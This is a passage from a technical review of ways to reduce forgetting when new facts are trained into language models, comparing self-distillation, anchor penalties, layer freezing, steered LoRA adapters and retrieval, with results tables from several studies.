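This expression does not contain the key of any subject the model already knew. A penalty on the size of the change therefore treats a step on the invented city "Bergadena" the same as a step on a random identifier, even though the first does far more damage to facts about real cities. A penalty on outputs acts on the answer scores, where the interference occurs. Self-distillation applies this penalty only to training questions, but the keys of real and invented cities overlap, so limiting how far the scores move for invented cities also limits how far they can move for Milan.

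The changes in the model's internal vectors are consistent with this explanation. With self-distillation, the vectors for held-out places drifted by only about 5%, the same as when the model learned random identifiers.

The group then tested which part of the output distribution needs the penalty. Applying it only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position (0.05% of the vocabulary) worked as well as applying it to the full vocabulary. These tokens held 91% to 92% of the teacher's probability. With 76 random tokens instead, the loss remained at about 10 points. Protection thus depends on the probabilities of the plausible alternatives, such as the other countries a city might belong to.

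The model may forget less partly for a simpler reason, which is that training stops raising the probability of each new answer so early. In the two-answer example, the odds of the new answer have to rise by a factor of about 170 to reach a probability of 0.63, but about 100,000 to reach 0.999. The test with random tokens doesn't rule this out, since a penalty on random tokens barely limits how likely the correct answer can become. A comparison with ordinary label smoothing would help test this, because smoothing also sets a target below 1 but uses no teacher.

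### Self-distillation and adapters

Kaplan and colleagues used LoRA only as a rival method and did not combine it with self-distillation. Combining them would take little extra memory, because the teacher and the student would share the frozen model and a developer would only have to save a second copy of the small adapter. But self-distillation protects knowledge by changing answers for some subjects without changing them for similar ones, and an adapter of very low rank may not have enough directions to do that.

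Related studies do not establish whether a KL penalty reduces forgetting in LoRA fine-tuning. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tests a KL penalty and a rank-16 adapter only as separate variants. *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (2025) reports that a KL penalty raised a 32B model's score 2.71 points above ordinary fine-tuning, and that 7B models gained more. That score reflects both what the models learned and what they kept, so it does not measure forgetting separately.

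Another kind of distillation with adapters did not help when O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one at a time, training a rank-16 adapter on the attention and MLP matrices for each fact and merging it into the model before moving on. The teacher was the current model with the new fact in its prompt, and the student learned to give similar answers without seeing the fact. After the twentieth fact, they asked the model about the first nineteen.

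| How the model learned each fact | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| The same statement repeated | 1% |
| Distillation on answers written by the teacher | 13% |
| Distillation on answers written by the student | 27% to 31% |
| Ordinary training on 24 varied examples | 46% |

In this experiment the teacher supplied the new fact rather than representing the old knowledge, as it does in self-distillation. The teacher had also received all the earlier updates, so it could pass on any damage they had caused. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well self-distillation would protect pretrained facts in an adapter.

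A follow-up test showed that how a model learns later facts affects its memory of an earlier fact more than how it learned that fact. O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten more. The model answered 44% to 48% of questions about the first fact correctly when it learned the later ten from varied examples, compared with 8% to 9% when it learned them from repeated statements. Changing the examples for the first fact had no clear effect. They caution that repeated statements also changed the weights more, so the smaller updates from varied examples may account for part of the benefit.

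### Anchoring popular facts

PopAnchor applies a penalty on outputs directly to an adapter. Zhang and colleagues developed it after finding that facts with popular answers are the most likely to break. They chose questions with such answers, called anchors, and penalized the model for changing its output on them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + 0.1\sum_{x\in\mathcal{A}} KL\bigl(p_{original}(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,p_{tuned}(\cdot\,|\,x)\bigr).$$

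$\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the ordinary loss on the update, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of anchors. The anchors come from parts of the fact graph with no path to the facts under test, so the method cannot work by rehearsing the test questions. Unlike replaying known facts, this method requires the model to match all the original probabilities, not just the correct answer. It needs no second copy of the model, since switching the adapter off gives the original probabilities.

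The group tested PopAnchor with rank-20 adapters on Qwen3.5-9B, using 30 false facts and 100 anchors. The table shows the share of previously correct answers that became wrong, averaged over distances of one to five links.

| Fact that the update changed | No anchors | Random anchors | Rare anchors | Popular anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 80.5% | 76.3% | 74.4% | 71.8% |
| Average | 77.1% | 73.0% | 69.8% | 66.4% |
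| Rare | 85.1% | 76.2% | 74.8% | 67.8% |
| All | 79.8% | 74.7% | 71.6% | 68.0% |

Popular anchors did best in every row, and as few as five reduced the damage, but the model still got more than two thirds of the connected facts wrong. Popularity can't be the whole explanation, because rare anchors would then have done worst, and they beat random ones by about 3 points.

Zhang and colleagues also added anchors to their test that used 100 false facts from CounterFact, and to a similar test that used MQuAKE-CF, a collection designed to test models on questions that combine several facts. The retested facts shared no entity with the updates or the anchors.

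| False facts and model | No anchors | Random | Rare | Similar to the update | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, Qwen3.5-9B | 89.9% | 76.4% | 86.3% | 79.6% | 72.1% |
| CounterFact, Gemma-4-31B-it | 76.5% | 68.5% | 65.9% | 77.7% | 55.7% |
| MQuAKE-CF, Qwen3.5-9B | 89.7% | 48.3% | 69.8% | 50.7% | 41.4% |
| MQuAKE-CF, Gemma-4-31B-it | 9.3% | 35.1% | 17.5% | 8.2% | 6.2% |

In the last row, holding outputs steady on random questions nearly quadrupled the damage, which is hard to explain and suggests that results may vary a lot between runs. The group also used only one batch of updates per collection, so the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence.

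Some of the benefit may also come from preserving answer style, since the scoring required an exact match. Anchors keep the model answering short factual questions in its original style, which would raise the score even if they protected no knowledge. Rescoring the same answers without requiring an exact match would show how much of the gain comes from style.

Anchors similar to the updates did no better than random ones on CounterFact, which seems to contradict the finding that facts similar to the new ones are most at risk. However, the test questions shared no entities with the updates, so similar anchors may have protected facts that the test did not include.

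### Training only some of the layers

A developer can freeze most of the weights if the model needs to learn a task but not the new facts in the data. Kaplan and colleagues trained different parts of Qwen2.5-1.5B on their mixture of known and new facts, updating whole weight matrices rather than adapters.

| Weights that training could change | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
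|---|---|---|
| One attention matrix | 0.005 to 0.006 | 0.901 to 0.927 |
| All attention matrices | 0.010 | 0.931 |
| MLP down matrix | 0.086 | 0.918 |
| MLP gate and up matrices | 0.242 | 0.883 |
| All MLP matrices | 0.941 | 0.782 |
| All weights | 0.946 | 0.780 |

Training attention alone prevented nearly all forgetting, but only because the model learned about 1% of the new facts. It still learned the task, answering 94.6% of the known training questions correctly. In the runs that learned more, held-out accuracy fell by roughly 1.4 to 2 points for every 10 points of new facts learned, regardless of which matrices were trained. Choosing which matrices to train therefore seems to limit how much the model learns without making each new fact less harmful.

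In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, training just the attention matrices, but all of them, no longer protected existing knowledge well enough. The models could learn new facts through attention alone, and they forgot old ones as a result. The group got the same protection as before only by training a single attention matrix, such as the key, value or output matrix.

Adapting only the attention matrices does not by itself protect existing knowledge. Zhang and colleagues adapted only the query and value matrices, yet about 80% of the retested answers in the PopAnchor experiment became wrong when they used no anchors. Their learning rate was five times that of Kaplan and colleagues, and their training data repeated each false fact in 150 forms, so a lower learning rate or less repetition might have done less harm.

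Freezing layers is more useful for ordinary instruction tuning. Kaplan and colleagues trained the 1.5B model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses in which facts appear only in passing. They then tested its knowledge. To measure how well it followed instructions, they counted how often another model rated the trained model's reply above a reference reply.

| Training | Replies preferred | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
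|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.8% | 0.820 |
| Full fine-tuning | 50.5% | 0.795 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 0.852 |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 0.860 |

Self-distillation and attention-only training both preserved more knowledge than plain fine-tuning. Their scores on the 229-question knowledge test differed by about two answers. Self-distillation used the same settings as in the earlier experiment, which suggests that it does not need careful tuning for each dataset.

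### Adapters that avoid important weight directions

Other methods steer the adapter's update away from parts of the weight matrix that seem important. Most of them start from the singular value decomposition of the original matrix. They assume that the components with the largest singular values, called the principal components, hold most of the model's knowledge, so they try to put the update into the minor components, which have smaller singular values.

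One way to do this is to start the adapter in the minor directions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SDC-LoRA*, found that this protection wears off, because the update drifts towards the principal directions as training continues. Their method, SDC-LoRA, shrinks the part of each gradient that lies along the principal directions and leaves the rest unchanged. In simplified form, if $P$ picks out the part of the gradient $G$ in the principal directions, training uses

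$$G' = \gamma\,PG + (I - P)\,G, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

If the principal part of a gradient has length 0.8 and the other part has length 0.6, the principal part accounts for 64% of the squared length. Scaling the principal part by $\gamma = 0.25$ reduces its length to 0.2 and its share to 10%. The adapter can still learn to use a principal direction if the training data produce gradients in that direction for long enough, but it learns more slowly.

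The researchers tested SDC-LoRA by training LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Chat on mathematics and code. It reduced forgetting on MMLU, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, and matched or improved scores on the trained tasks. Because the models were taught skills, the experiment did not test training on new facts, which does the most damage to stored facts.

Several related methods restrict the adapter in other ways:

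- Xiong and Xie, in *OPLoRA*, remove the principal directions from the update altogether. They multiply it on both sides by projections, $P_L\,\Delta W\,P_R$, where $P_R$ sends each protected input direction $v_i$ to zero. The adapted matrix then gives exactly the same output for $v_i$ as the original.
- *Controlled Low-Rank Adaptation with Subspace Regularization for Continued Training* constrains the update's null space, the set of inputs for which the update changes nothing.
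- *Put the Space of LoRA Initialization to the Extreme* (2025) chooses the matrix $A$ so that $AX \approx 0$ for a sample $X$ of the model's internal vectors. In one version, training changes only $B$, so the outputs for that sample stay nearly the same however much the adapter learns.
- *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* links forgetting to uncontrolled growth in the adapter's singular values.
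- Yang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SLoRA*, filter out components of the adapter that they consider noise, judging them by their similarity to the original model's directions.

The third method comes closest to preventing the interference that the memory model describes, since an adapter with $Ak = 0$ for an old key $k$ cannot change the fact stored under that key. But an adapter that doesn't respond to any direction used by the keys of real cities will barely respond to a new city either, because the new key lies mostly in the same directions. Steering should therefore work best for new facts that are unlike the model's existing knowledge, and those facts do the least harm even without steering.

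*PALoRA* protects the directions that appear important for a reasoning task, which may not be the principal ones. It first uses reinforcement learning on the task to rescale the singular values of each MLP matrix. It treats the 64 singular components whose values changed most as important, then penalizes the adapter for writing to their output directions. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only about 2% of the components it chose for mathematics were among the 64 with the largest singular values.

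Unlike SDC-LoRA, PALoRA was designed for teaching facts. In the main test, rank-16 adapters learned up to 1,000 TriviaQA facts that had been Unknown to the model. The table gives results for 1,000 facts and uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, to test what the model kept. CorDA is an adapter method that uses sample inputs to choose its directions.

| Method | New facts recalled | GSM8K |
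|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 78.5% |
| LoRA | 61.7% | 72.3% |
| CorDA | 62.2% | 60.5% |
| OPLoRA | 62.3% | 76.7% |
| PALoRA | 62.6% | 81.1% |

PALoRA ended above the original model because it keeps the rescaled singular values, which had raised the GSM8K score to 83.9% before the adapter learned any facts. Part of its lead over plain LoRA therefore comes from extra training in mathematics. A separate comparison gives better evidence for steering because all its runs had the same mathematics training. The model scored 80.1% when the penalty protected the chosen directions, 77.6% when it protected the 64 strongest and 72.6% when it protected random ones. Across the three runs, the adapter learned about 57% to 61% of the new facts.

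Higher rank weakened the protection. As rank increased from 8 to 64, recall of the new facts rose from 60.5% to 70.5%, while the GSM8K score fell from 81.0% to 69.4%.

These results don't show whether the model kept its old facts. The SDC-LoRA experiments trained the model on skills and tested its knowledge, while the PALoRA experiments trained it on facts and tested mostly reasoning. A direct test would teach new facts with a steered adapter and then measure accuracy on held-out known facts, as Kaplan and colleagues did with LoRA.

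In their experiment with twenty facts, O'Neill and colleagues tested a penalty from an earlier method, O-LoRA, which keeps the input directions of each new adapter at right angles to those of the previous ones. On a scale from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for identical ones, the penalty reduced the overlap between adapters from 0.0076 to 0.0029. Accuracy on earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to establish a benefit. The adapters hardly overlapped even without the penalty, yet the model failed more than half of the questions in both cases. Facts can still interfere when the adapters' directions are separate, because the model's internal vector for an old question can have a component along every adapter's directions.

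### Keeping facts outside the weights

The surest way to protect stored facts is to avoid training the model on new ones. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) instead searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and puts them in the prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the model cannot forget anything, and its abstention and calibration on other questions stay the same.

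The experiment by O'Neill and colleagues allows a rough comparison between putting facts in the prompt and training them into adapters. With the relevant invented fact in its prompt, the original model correctly answered 83.3% of questions that required applying the fact or combining it with other knowledge. After learning twenty facts through merged adapters, the model correctly answered 45.6% of such questions about the earlier facts. The two tests used different facts, and the prompt always contained the right one, whereas a real search for it would sometimes fail. If a failed search always led to a wrong answer, the search would need to find the right fact about 55% of the time to match the adapters ($0.456/0.833 \approx 0.55$).

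Adding facts to the weights also made the model worse at using facts in its prompt. After the twenty updates, its accuracy when given a new fact in the prompt dropped from 83.3% to 73.9%. Its average score on 100 unrelated questions about mathematics, general knowledge and formatting fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. A developer who plans to add facts through both the weights and the prompt should therefore test retrieval on the tuned model as well as the original.

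Retrieval also has weaknesses. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* notes that it relies on similarity and splits documents into chunks, which can separate related evidence. This matters most for questions that need several facts. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) compares retrieval with two kinds of fine-tuning on such questions, including some about recent events. It notes that earlier comparisons focused mainly on single facts.

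Loading an adapter only when it is needed is a compromise between the two. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) describes several ways to do this. Developers can train one adapter per document in advance, or use a second network to turn a document directly into adapter weights. Another method selects from a library of adapters for each token and layer, without further training. The paper also cites evidence that knowledge in an adapter and knowledge in the prompt are largely complementary, so a system can use both for the same question.

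The benefit depends on how well the system decides when to load an adapter. In the rank-1 experiment by Pletenev and colleagues, an adapter trained on ten facts made the model lose 15% of its HighlyKnown facts. If the system loaded that adapter by mistake for a random 5% of questions about those facts, the loss would shrink to $0.15 \times 0.05$, or less than 1%. But its mistakes would cluster around the adapter's subject. A system that loads an adapter about Swiss towns will tend to load it for other questions about Switzerland, and old facts that resemble the new ones are probably among those the adapter damages most. A developer should therefore test a switchable adapter on known facts from its own subject, not only on general questions for which it would stay off.
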